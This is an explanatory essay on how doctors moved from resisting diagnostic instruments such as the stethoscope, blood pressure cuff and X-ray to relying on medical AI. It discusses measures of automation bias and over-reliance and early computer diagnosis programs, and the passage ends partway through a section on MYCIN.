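# How doctors went from resisting diagnostic machines to over-relying on them, and what this predicts for human oversight of AI

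## What counts as over-relying on a diagnostic machine

A diagnostic machine is any device or program that produces a sign, a measurement or a conclusion that doctors use in diagnosis. Stethoscopes, blood pressure cuffs and X-ray machines are examples, as are the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that now analyze scans and suggest possible diagnoses. Doctors argued against many of these machines at first but later used several of them daily.

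By 2026 the warnings had shifted to doctors relying too much on machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims that list AI as a possible factor. The regulator of British doctors has also received referrals about misuse of AI. Both facts come from an opinion article, so they show that the worry has reached lawyers and regulators, but they are very little evidence of how often doctors go wrong.

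Critics now say that doctors, who once distrusted diagnostic machines, trust them too much. How could anyone tell whether the critics are right? The answer also matters to people who supervise AI outside medicine, because many safeguards depend on human oversight, which means that a person can notice, reject or correct a machine's output. Human oversight is the usual plan for an AI advisor, a system that recommends a conclusion or action for a person to judge before it takes effect.

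### What the doctor gets from the machine

A diagnostic machine can sharpen a doctor's senses, take a measurement, or give a conclusion. A stethoscope makes heart and lung sounds easier to hear, but the doctor still has to work out what they mean. A blood pressure cuff measures the pressure, so the doctor doesn't have to estimate it but still has to interpret it. Diagnostic software gives a conclusion, such as "probably pneumonia" or "no cancer on this image". One device can do two of these things. For example, a modern electrocardiograph prints a tracing of the heart's electrical activity and often a computer's interpretation of it.

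A conclusion is harder to check than a measurement. A doctor who doubts a blood pressure reading can take it again, try the other arm or use another cuff. Repetition helps much less with a program that always returns the same output for the same input. Sánchez argues that checking a diagnosis also takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, so the machine saves little work if the doctor checks it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits an older finding. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies of people who gave automated advice too much weight. The prevailing view was that this happens when people do several tasks at once, but Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where the output was complex to verify.

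Doctors also get little help from experience here. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that physicians often receive no feedback on whether a diagnosis was right. Even a doctor who does get feedback sees one patient at a time, which makes it hard to learn a machine's error rate. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

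Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a medical image or live video for a clinician to examine. It falls somewhere between a tool that sharpens the doctor's senses and one that gives a conclusion. Checking a mark is quick because the doctor only has to look at the marked spot. But to find a tumor the software left unmarked, the doctor has to search the whole image, just as they would without the software.

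### Adoption, reliance and dependence

Adoption means using a machine at all, and an adoption curve plots the share of users, sites or cases using a technology over time. Reliance means letting the machine's output change one's judgment, and dependence means doing worse without it. These three don't always occur together. For example, if every doctor in a hospital opens the computer's diagnosis but none ever changes a decision because of it, the hospital has full adoption but no reliance.

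Researchers have several ways to put a number on reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two. The "switch fraction" is how often people drop their initial answer for the machine's. The "weight of advice" suits answers on a continuous scale:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (machine's answer − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, the machine estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the machine's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make this kind of estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The average weight of advice was 0.51, on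 a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1, so the experts moved about halfway toward the machine's estimates on average.

Knowing that a person moved halfway toward the machine's estimate is not enough to show over-reliance, because the move helps if the estimate is good and hurts if it is bad. When a person's first answer already matches the machine's, such measures also cannot show whether the person relied on the machine or simply agreed with it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

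Doctors can also become dependent on a machine, as people do on almost any useful tool. They would estimate blood pressure badly without a cuff, and few people regard this as a problem. The worry is about skills that doctors still need. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Researchers have looked for it in colonoscopy by testing doctors' unaided detection before and after AI arrived. Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill because a machine did the work during training. Neither requires misplaced trust. A doctor who correctly follows an excellent machine for ten years could lose the skill without ever having followed a wrong output.

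### Names for the errors

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A test that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so either figure is of little use without the other. Both can be measured for a machine, a doctor or the two working together. In a Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI-supported figures measure the performance of radiologists working with the machine, not of the machine alone.

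Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It causes two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as radiologists did in mammography experiments that included deliberately wrong suggestions. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found both kinds of error among people using software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. When the software wrongly gave no alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did without the software. They also acted on false alerts.

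Complacency means checking a machine less often or less carefully because it has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) ties it to situations where other tasks compete for a person's attention. In clinical settings, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several things at once and when their shift is ending. Complacency is hard to notice partly because it does no visible damage until the machine makes a mistake.

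From here on, over-reliance means following a machine's wrong output when the person's own judgment would have been right. Under-reliance means rejecting a right output and staying with one's own wrong judgment. The distinction is older than medical AI. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes "misuse" and "disuse" of automation, and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Doctors still reject correct output too. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), doctors looking for early cancer in the esophagus disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached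 a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how the two faults combine. A doctor and a machine judge the same 100 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a bone is broken. The machine is right in 90, and the doctor never changes an answer that the machine agrees with.

| | Cases | Doctor alone is right | Doctor with machine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
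| Machine is wrong | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Machine is right | 90 | 70 | 78 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 81 |

Of the 10 cases the machine gets wrong, the doctor, working alone, would have judged 8 correctly, but gets only 3 right after seeing the machine's output. The doctor has given up 5 correct answers, so the over-reliance rate is 5/8, or 62.5%.

In the 90 cases where the machine is right, the doctor alone would have been wrong in 20. Seeing the machine's answer corrects 8 of those, and the doctor stays wrong in the other 12, so the under-reliance rate is 12/20, or 60%. The same doctor also follows the machine too readily when it is wrong. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 US Army report, that human operators often show both faults.

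With the machine, the doctor gets 81 answers right instead of 78, because the 8 corrections outnumber the 5 losses. The machine alone gets 90. A doctor who copied every output would therefore also get 90, with an over-reliance rate of 100%. This makes it hard to treat over-reliance as a simple measure of harm, since the most over-reliant doctor possible is more accurate in this example than the one who tries to judge. A doctor who accepted all 20 corrections and kept all 8 of the right answers that the machine contradicted would score 98, but that requires telling the machine's good outputs from its bad ones.

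The rate also depends heavily on which cases are counted. Some researchers count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) calls the traditional view. By that count, the doctor over-relies in 7 of the 10 cases with wrong advice, including 2 that the doctor would have got wrong anyway. Dividing the other 5, which the doctor would have got right alone, by all 100 cases gives 5%. So the same doctor can have an over-reliance rate of 5%, 62.5% or 70%, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which definition was used.

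### Measuring it in real doctors

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the invented example. Forty-six physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Based on the published counts, the AI system's answers were right about 87.5% of the time.

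The physicians showed both faults. In 48 decisions only the physician was right at first, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the correct answer. In 171 decisions only the machine was right, and in 61 of these (36%) the physician did not adopt its answer. The over-reliance figure is rough because it rests on only 48 decisions. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without a machine, so some of the changes may have come from reconsideration alone.

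Rosbach and colleagues report a much lower automation bias rate, 7%. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a cutoff that matters for DNA testing. Experts switched from right to wrong when given a wrong estimate by the machine in 38 cases, and from wrong to right with its help in 29. But the 7% is 38 out of all 560 assessments, including the many in which the machine was right and so could not have misled the expert. It corresponds to the 5% in the worked example and is not comparable to the 35% from the skin disease study.

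All of these rates also depend on who decides the right answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured over-reliance at 15.6% using the original labels on a set of medical images. The figure was 7.8% when measured against an independent standard set by radiologists, with ambiguous images excluded.

In ordinary practice a doctor often sees the machine's output straight away and never records a first answer. Researchers can then compare doctors who see the output with doctors who do not. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did this with 13 family doctors and 260 simulated patients. The AI system produced suggestions for every consultation, but doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the system was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched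 its wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 cases (57%) where they could see it and in 19 of 47 cases (40%) where they could not. Matches occurred even when the suggestion was hidden because hard cases mislead both doctors and machines. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the study leaves open whether the system misled anyone. The company that makes the system is listed among the authors' affiliations.

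Easier measures do not solve the problem. One is to ask people how much they trust a machine, but in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a group of mostly nurses reported less trust in wrong recommendations and still accepted half of them. Hospitals could also track the override rate, the share of machine outputs that the responsible person rejects or changes. A rate near zero might mean that doctors have stopped checking, but as Sánchez points out, it might equally mean that the machine is accurate, the cases are simple or the workflow gives doctors no real chance to disagree.

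High use and high acceptance of a diagnostic machine can be good signs. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and then saw an AI system's diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the system in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and in 395 of those (79%) they switched to its answer. Of those 395 final diagnoses, 379 were right, although the 79% alone might have suggested that the clinicians were deferring to the system. The researchers could tell deference from good judgment only because they had each clinician's initial diagnosis.

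## How doctors came to accept the stethoscope, the blood pressure cuff and the X-ray

Historians of the first diagnostic machines work from case records, medical journals and doctors' own complaints. From these sources, they can tell fairly well when doctors began using an instrument, but much less well whether it made them more accurate, because they rarely have a doctor's initial diagnosis to compare with the final one.

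The stethoscope, the thermometer, the blood pressure cuff and the X-ray machine each competed with something doctors already did with their hands or ears. The cuff became routine in about 15 to 20 years, at least in the United States, while the thermometer took about 250. Doctors' objections explain only part of these delays.

### The stethoscope

Until the early nineteenth century, doctors diagnosed mainly from what patients told them. Reiser writes in *Technological Medicine* that some seventeenth-century physicians even gave opinions by letter. When they did see a patient, they looked at the face, tongue and urine and felt the pulse, but for social reasons they rarely pressed or probed the body. Since the thirteenth century, universities had taught medicine much as they taught theology and law, through texts and debate. Their graduates considered work with hands or instruments beneath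 them and left it to surgeons and other healers of lower status.

Some physicians were uneasy about relying on patients' accounts, which could be vague or wrong. The anatomist Giovanni Battista Morgagni had shown in 1761 that particular diseases leave particular damage in the organs, but doctors could see that damage only after the patient died.

The French doctor René Laennec found a way to detect some internal diseases in living patients. In 1816, at the Necker Hospital in Paris, he wanted to listen to a young woman's heart but thought it improper to put his ear to her chest. He rolled some sheets of paper into a tube and heard her heart more clearly than he had ever heard one with his ear alone. He then made a wooden version and spent three years comparing patients' chest sounds with their symptoms and using autopsies to check which had pointed to the right disease.

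Laennec discovered that some patients' voices seemed to come straight out of the chest and up the tube of the stethoscope. He heard this in about twenty patients, most of them with advanced tuberculosis. Several had no symptoms of the disease, but autopsies showed that they had it too. He called this the only certain sign of tuberculosis.

Reiser describes several reasons why many doctors opposed the stethoscope. Some thought that only a person with a musician's ear could tell the sounds apart. Doctors eventually agreed that a learner needed several weeks to pick up the basics and several months to become skilled. Established physicians did not want to be students again or give up methods they felt secure in. Others worried that the public would associate them with tradesmen or surgeons if they carried a tool. Doctors also asked why they should diagnose a disease precisely when they had no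 effective treatment for it. Supporters replied that a doctor who recognized an incurable disease could at least stop aggressive treatment and make the patient comfortable.

In Reiser's view, enthusiasts for the stethoscope did the most harm to its acceptance. They belittled older methods and promised certainty, so people who tried the instrument were disappointed. In 1848 Oliver Wendell Holmes, a professor at Harvard Medical School, mocked the enthusiasts in a comic ballad about a young Boston doctor who trusts his new stethoscope while two flies buzz in a spider's web inside it. Doctors were joking about excessive trust in a diagnostic machine 32 years after Laennec's paper tube, while other doctors still distrusted it, partly because of the enthusiasts' overconfidence.

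Autopsies helped settle the argument. Reiser recounts a public contest in which a critic of the stethoscope examined a patient without it and a supporter examined the same patient with it. The patient died, and the autopsy showed that the supporter was right. A single patient proves very little, but both sides had accepted a test that did not depend on anyone's reputation. The stethoscope also increased doctors' authority, because they could rely less on what patients told them.

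Reiser gives no yearly count of stethoscope users, so there is no adoption curve. *Clinical Thermometry*, a nineteenth-century text on measuring temperature, contains a clue to how far the stethoscope had been accepted. Doctors had once feared that patients would object to having their chests tapped and listened to, but by the time of this text patients were often dissatisfied with a visit without a thorough examination.

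### The thermometer

Doctors judged fever by touch for centuries after they could have measured it. *History of accidental hypothermia* dates the first thermometer for clinical use to 1612, but early thermometers were of doubtful accuracy, and some were a foot long and took 20 minutes to give a reading. *Infrared Thermography in Wound Care, Surgery, and Sports Medicine* recounts that in 1866 the English physician Thomas Clifford Allbutt designed one that was six inches long and took five minutes. Two years later the German physician Carl Wunderlich published temperatures from nearly 25,000 patients and described how they varied in 32 diseases, which gave doctors a guide to what the readings meant.

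Allbutt (1905), in *The Importance of Blood Pressure in Clinical Medicine*, recalled that some practical doctors had dismissed his thermometer as a fad and thought that anyone who needed it to recognize a fever lacked clinical perception. *Clinical Thermometry* gives two reasons not to rely on touch: a hand cannot fit closely against every part of the body, and it warms or cools the skin it is testing.

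Doctors were willing to let nurses and patients use the thermometer. *Clinical Thermometry* recommended it partly because any nurse or patient could apply it, so the doctor only had to read the number. By 1873 Edward Seguin had written a manual for mothers and nurses, though the reviewer in *Family Thermometry* (1873) doubted that many mothers would take careful readings when they could rely on the physician. In 1896 Glaister, in *"The Hospital" Nursing Mirror*, told nurses that physicians needed a record of patients' daily temperatures. Nurses now took the readings, but doctors still decided what a fever meant.

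Many clinical thermometers were inaccurate even after doctors began using them routinely. *Inaccurate Clinical Thermometers* (1905) reports that small dealers across the United States were sending theirs to the Bureau of Standards for testing. In some cases the bureau rejected as many as 75%, often for errors of seven-tenths of a degree or more. The dealers sent them after an article had exposed the problem, so the figure is a poor guide to the average thermometer. But it suggests that doctors and hospitals had been buying cheap thermometers without checking them.

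### The pulse recorder most doctors ignored

Doctors also prided themselves on reading the pulse by touch. They could judge its speed and rhythm, and they believed they could judge its pressure. In 1860 the French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey introduced a convenient sphygmograph, a device strapped to the wrist. Its lever rested on the artery and drew each beat as a curve on moving paper.

The *Lancet*, a British medical journal, doubted from the start that the sphygmograph, an instrument that traced the pulse on paper, would be useful in practice. Most doctors ignored it, according to *Physiological Apparatus in the Wellcome Museum* (Lawrence, 1978). One exception was Frederick Mahomed, a London doctor who used it to show that blood pressure rose in patients with kidney disease before protein appeared in their urine. In 1872 he complained that most of his profession barely knew the instrument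 existed.

Doctors who did without the sphygmograph, which traced the pulse as a curve, had missed little of immediate use. A spring pressed the device against the artery, and the curve changed with the spring's pressure. Marey's original model had no scale for that pressure, so a doctor could not reproduce the setting at the next visit. The device itself also produced some features of the curves. Even good tracings at first added little to what a trained doctor could feel with a finger. Researchers studied the shape and height of the curve and largely ignored rhythm until about 1900, when new discoveries about irregular heartbeats made it important.

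The homeopath Robert Dudgeon made the sphygmograph more convenient in 1881 by bringing out a pocket-sized model. Lawrence (1979), in the second part of *Physiological Apparatus in the Wellcome Museum*, reports that it became the most popular sphygmograph in Britain but still made little impression on ordinary practice. William Broadbent, who wrote a 300-page book on feeling the pulse with the finger, warned in 1890 that an enthusiast could get whatever result he hoped for from a tracing without meaning to. Broadbent was obviously attached to the older method, but the danger he described was real, and researchers now try to prevent it by hiding the expected result from the person who reads the tracing.

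Some institutions that owned a sphygmograph used it only occasionally. *Bloody technology* (2017) follows its use through the casebooks of two English asylums, where the tracings appear in clusters, probably because a medical officer took them when he had time. One manual of the period took two full pages to explain how to position the arm and set up the equipment, which was difficult, especially if the patient was distressed.

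### The blood pressure cuff

A finger on an artery is a poor pressure gauge for a simple physical reason. It feels the total force of the artery pushing against it:

force = pressure × area of contact

If two arteries have the same pressure but one has twice the area under the finger, the larger one pushes twice as hard and seems to have a higher pressure. The sphygmograph had the same defect as feeling the pulse by hand. Lawrence (1979), in the third part of *Physiological Apparatus in the Wellcome Museum*, quotes Allbutt, who compared this mistake to an engineer confusing the total pressure in a boiler with the pressure per square inch.

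Allbutt used to ask confident colleagues to feel the artery at the wrist, then the larger one in the upper arm. The honest ones admitted that the pressure in the upper arm felt much higher, although the two pressures were almost the same. He also described an experienced physician who took blood pressure seriously but judged by touch that a patient's was not raised. The instrument read 210 millimeters of mercury, when a healthy student might have 100. Allbutt was an advocate and chose a striking case, but any doctor could repeat his test with the two arteries.

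The Vienna physiologist Samuel von Basch described a blood pressure gauge in 1880. The user pressed a small water-filled bulb onto the artery until the pulse disappeared, and the gauge showed how much pressure this took. The device was awkward to use, and in 1896 the Italian physician Scipione Riva-Rocci replaced the bulb with an inflatable cuff that squeezed the whole upper arm. The doctor pumped up the cuff until the pulse at the wrist disappeared, then read the systolic pressure, the peak reached with each heartbeat, from a column of mercury.

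Historians differ about how much doctors used the gauges that came before the cuff. Naqvi (1998), in *Who was the first to monitor blood pressure during anaesthesia?*, describes them as popular with physicians. Lawrence calls them research tools for a few specialists, and notes that neither the *Lancet* nor the *British Medical Journal* published an article on such an instrument before 1897. Lawrence's evidence is firmer, at least for Britain. The 1897 article, by Leonard Hill and Harold Barnard, described their own arm cuff. With it, they recorded rapid falls in pressure of 20 to 40 millimeters in six patients under chloroform.

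The surgeon Harvey Cushing did much to promote the cuff in the United States. In 1893, when he was a medical student, a patient died while he was giving the ether (Wood Library-Museum, *Cushing, Riva-Rocci and Intraoperative Blood Pressure*). He saw Riva-Rocci's cuff in Pavia in 1901 and introduced blood pressure measurement during surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital later that year. Cushing wanted an instrument simple enough for a nurse or orderly to use, with the physician interpreting the results, as was already done with the thermometer.

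American doctors did not widely adopt the blood pressure cuff until about 1910, and the form they adopted was harder to use. The medical news outlet Healio's *The mercury sphygmomanometer* (2009) links the change to a method that the Russian surgeon Nikolai Korotkoff presented in 1905. The doctor listens through a stethoscope to the artery just below the cuff while letting the pressure fall, instead of feeling for the pulse. Tapping sounds begin at the systolic pressure, then become muffled and stop near the diastolic pressure, the low point between beats.

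Physicians considered this skilled listening much worthier of them than the earlier method. Nurses had quickly taken over the thermometer, but the cuff stayed with physicians. Healio's article cites a 1998 study by the historian Christopher Crenner of how the cuff entered American practice. On this account, doctors resisted the cuff when it replaced their prized skill with a number that a nurse could obtain, and accepted it once using it had become a skill of their own.

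Korotkoff's method also had a medical advantage, because it gave the diastolic pressure, which Riva-Rocci's original method did not. A doctor with no concern for status might have preferred it for that reason alone, so the timing fits both explanations. Physicians kept the cuff for themselves after letting others take over the thermometer. This is better evidence that control mattered, although listening for faint sounds was also harder than reading a thermometer.

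Some early supporters also promised too much. A reviewer of Theodore Janeway's textbook *The Clinical Study of Blood-Pressure* (1904) wrote that the blood pressure cuff could reliably register the finest differences in pressure. Allbutt, who had far more experience with it, claimed only to sort patients into rough groups such as normal, moderately raised and very high.

Doctors made the cuff routine before they had agreed on how to read it. Some took the diastolic pressure when the sounds became muffled and others when they disappeared, so two doctors could record different numbers for the same patient. An insurance company called for a standard in 1917 and the US Bureau of Standards did the same in 1924, but doctors did not settle on one until the 1970s. They also disagreed about how much the numbers mattered. Allbutt was already urging everyone over 45 to have their pressure taken at least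 every five years, but many doctors regarded high pressure as a normal part of aging. A large American study linked it to heart disease only in 1961.

In the 1916 edition of his textbook on blood pressure, the Philadelphia physician Francis Faught described the cuff as part of almost every physician's equipment (Faught, 1916). He may have been inclined to exaggerate, given his subject, and a doctor could own a cuff without using it much. British doctors seem to have been slower to adopt it. Lawrence found few references to the cuff in their journals until well into the twentieth century, and the dispute over whether to rely on the finger or the instrument lasted at least until the First World War.

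### The X-ray machine

Doctors were far more enthusiastic about the X-ray. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery at the end of 1895 with a picture of the bones in his wife's hand, and within a year authors had published 49 books and more than 1,000 articles about it. The equipment was cheap and easy to use. It could also spare patients a painful examination, in which the doctor gripped the limb on either side of a suspected break and tried to move the two pieces of bone separately. By 1900 medical authors widely described the X-ray as the best way to diagnose a fracture.

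Howell (2016), in *Early Clinical Use of the X-Ray*, checked this enthusiasm against the records of Pennsylvania Hospital in Philadelphia, which bought an X-ray machine in 1897. He sampled about 400 case records from each of four years and counted the patients who had an X-ray.

| Year | All patients | Without tonsil patients | Fracture patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.31% | 1.33% | 8.7% |
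| 1909 | 6.97% | 8.19% | 50% |
| 1920 | 16.78% | 22.02% | 100% |
| 1925 | 25.25% | 32.54% | 85.7% |

Howell left tonsil patients out of the second set of figures because they usually stayed only one night and did not need an X-ray. Tonsil removal was becoming very popular, so including these patients makes X-ray use appear to grow more slowly than it did among people with more serious illnesses.

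The fracture figures are the most informative because doctors agreed that X-rays were good at finding fractures, but the figures cover very few patients. Howell's margins of error match 2 of 23 patients in 1900, 9 of 18 in 1909, 14 of 14 in 1920 and 12 of 14 in 1925. The apparent fall after 1920 therefore comes from two patients, but the earlier rise is too large to be chance. Howell found a similar pattern at the New York Hospital.

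The hospital had an X-ray machine for years before its doctors relied on it to make diagnoses. In the early years, the few patients who were X-rayed waited an average of 10 to 12 days after admission, by which time the doctor had already diagnosed and treated the fracture. Howell concludes that doctors just wanted to see what the break looked like. By 1925 the typical wait was well under a day, and doctors were using the pictures to decide what was wrong.

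Howell attributes the change largely to how the hospital organized the work. Until 1909 the chief medical resident ran the X-ray machine and other equipment on top of many other duties. In 1910 a former chief resident stayed on for a year to run it, declared it obsolete and insisted on a new one. In 1912 the hospital gave the job to David Bowen, who made a career of it. Bowen had his own department and later an assistant, and he kept a share of the fees from paying patients, so he had professional and financial reasons to encourage X-rays.

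The hospital also introduced standard forms for test results, which made it easy for a doctor to see when a result was missing. Howell argues that such forms encouraged the use of tests. All these changes came within the same 25 years, along with better equipment, and Howell's figures cannot show how much each contributed. They do show that doctors were not just waiting for someone to invent the machine or for the hospital to buy it.

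X-ray specialists also had to establish that X-ray work was a medical job. In the early years, photographers and other entrepreneurs took X-rays for anyone who would pay, and some people gave them to sweethearts as portraits. Radiologists argued that, unlike photographers, they were consultants who sold an expert opinion rather than a picture. Some compared themselves to a doctor who reports a blood count without handing over the slide.

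Physicians also secured a skilled role for themselves with the cuff. They did not always need to hold the instrument, as the thermometer shows, but in all these cases, including the stethoscope, they kept the authority to decide what the result meant. None of these machines threatened that authority, because none produced a diagnosis.

### How much of this was resistance?

Pennsylvania Hospital bought an X-ray machine within two years of Röntgen's discovery, and Howell describes no campaign against it there, so "resistance" is a poor description of the machine's early years at the hospital. Most British doctors ignored the sphygmograph rather than resisting it. An adoption curve alone can't show whether doctors opposed a machine, had nobody to run it or had never heard of it. Opinion was divided even over the cuff. In *Accurate Determination of Blood Pressure as an Aid to Diagnosis* (1904),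 Glenny, a hospital physician in Buffalo, New York, praised the practiced finger but still recommended the cuff as much more accurate.

The doctors who objected did so partly out of concern for their status. A physician might not want to look like a tradesman, or to seem unable to recognize a fever without help. These worries were understandable in a profession that depended on reputation, but they were unrelated to whether the instruments worked.

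Price was a stronger objection to some instruments than to others. *A New Sphygmoscope* (1880) called the sphygmograph expensive and complex, but it was promoting a cheaper rival. A reviewer in *The Sphygmograph* (1874) predicted, roughly correctly, that the instrument would never enter general practice and would be useful only in hospitals. With the thermometer, time was a bigger objection than price. A doctor with a full ward had good reason to refuse an instrument that took 20 minutes per patient, and much less reason once Allbutt had cut this to five.

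Doctors who objected that early instruments performed poorly were often right. *The Sphygmometer, &c*, a review from about 1835, discusses a French report on an early pulse gauge. The investigators had two equally skilled people use the gauge in turn on the same patient's artery and record their readings separately. The readings differed materially, so the investigators concluded that the gauge was no more precise than feeling the pulse. This was a fair test, and a modern evaluator might begin the same way. But some doctors still preferred the finger in 1905, when the instruments were much better and the old objection no longer held.

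The early case for the X-ray deserved more suspicion than it received. In 1898 Francis Williams, a Boston physician, told a medical society that nobody needed to fear the rays. Operators at the time tested their tubes by holding a hand in the beam and looking for a glow, and the radiation later proved dangerous to them and their patients. Patients also feared the electrical equipment, and loose wires in hospitals did occasionally electrocute people.

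Doctors also feared losing their skills. Around 1900 many of them believed that instruments had already made doctors less observant than earlier generations. The 1880 note on the sphygmoscope said that no mechanical device could ever equal an educated touch in diagnosis. A lecture in *"The Hospital" Nursing Mirror* said that doctors were relying more and more on instruments, but that careful examination of the patient was as necessary as ever.

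This forecast was largely correct. The cuff replaced the finger as the standard way to judge blood pressure, and doctors' skill with the stethoscope later declined too. But it was a weak objection to the cuff, because doctors had never been very good at judging pressure by touch. An experienced doctor could miss a pressure of 210. Cushing expected the cuff to improve doctors' touch, since they could compare what they felt with a number and learn from the difference. This would work only if they kept feeling the pulse before they looked at the reading.

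## Why doctors turned down computer diagnosis

Doctors who used a stethoscope, a thermometer or an X-ray machine still decided for themselves what was wrong with the patient. From the 1950s, researchers tried to hand part of that decision to formulas, and later to computers. The doctor would still examine the patient, but a program would combine the findings and name the most likely disease. Several programs matched or outperformed doctors in tests, but few doctors used them in everyday practice.

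### Formulas against clinical judgment

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks over the facts and forms a judgment. In the statistical method, later also called mechanical, a fixed rule turns the facts into a prediction, for example by adding up points. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the experts clearly did better in at most one.

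*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behavior that compared experts' predictions with those made by rules. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Even when the two are equally accurate, the rule is the better choice in practice because it costs very little to apply once it has been developed.

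Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Doctors often know things about a patient that a formula leaves out, but they may also see exceptions where there are none.

*Why Doctors Reject Tools That Make Their Jobs Easier*, a physician's essay in Scientific American, describes a case where human judgment helped. A children's hospital in Philadelphia used an algorithm to find the few feverish children who had deadly infections. Alone, the algorithm caught 86.2% of them. When experienced doctors and nurses also examined the children, the figure rose to 99.4%, and the staff dismissed many of the algorithm's false alarms. The staff could gather information at the bedside that wasn't in the records the algorithm relied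 on.

### The Leeds program for abdominal pain

F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain, a common problem with a fairly short list of likely causes. It used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities when new evidence arrives. In its simplest form, the calculation for each disease is:

weight = share of patients with the disease × share of those who have finding 1 × share of those who have finding 2 × …

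The program then divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get probabilities that add up to 100%. In an invented example, 30% of patients have appendicitis and 70% have harmless pain. Tenderness in the lower right of the abdomen occurs in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with harmless pain. For a patient with this tenderness, appendicitis gets a weight of 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 and harmless pain gets 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The probability of appendicitis is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, up from 30%.

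In 1971 the Leeds team tried the program on 304 patients in a surgical unit. They entered the findings of the registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, and kept the computer's answer from the doctors treating the patient. The program's leading diagnosis was right for 91.8% of patients. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 79.6%, despite often arriving hours later, when the signs were clearer.

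The senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients whose pain turned out to have no serious cause, and surgeons performed more than 20 operations that found nothing to treat. The program made the same mistake with only six patients. But its developers ran the test themselves, in their own hospital, and the rates of each disease and symptom in Leeds might not hold elsewhere.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a trial of computer diagnosis in eight centers, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. After the computers were introduced, the accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and doctors used the system in about three-quarters of eligible cases. Because the trial compared periods before and after the computers arrived, it cannot separate the effect of their advice from that of other changes,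 such as more careful recording of symptoms. It does show that many doctors would use computer diagnosis when a trial built it into their work.

The Leeds team compared their program to a stethoscope because doctors were free to disregard either one. The comparison understated how new the program was, since it gave a diagnosis, which a stethoscope can't do.

### MYCIN and INTERNIST-1

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, recommended drugs for serious infections. It relied on specialists' knowledge rather than counts of past patients. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999) describes its main innovation as combining if-then rules with certainty factors, numbers that express how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. For example, one rule might identify a bacterium from its shape and staining with a certainty of 0.6. If a second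 rule supported the same answer with a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN closed half of the remaining gap to 1:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

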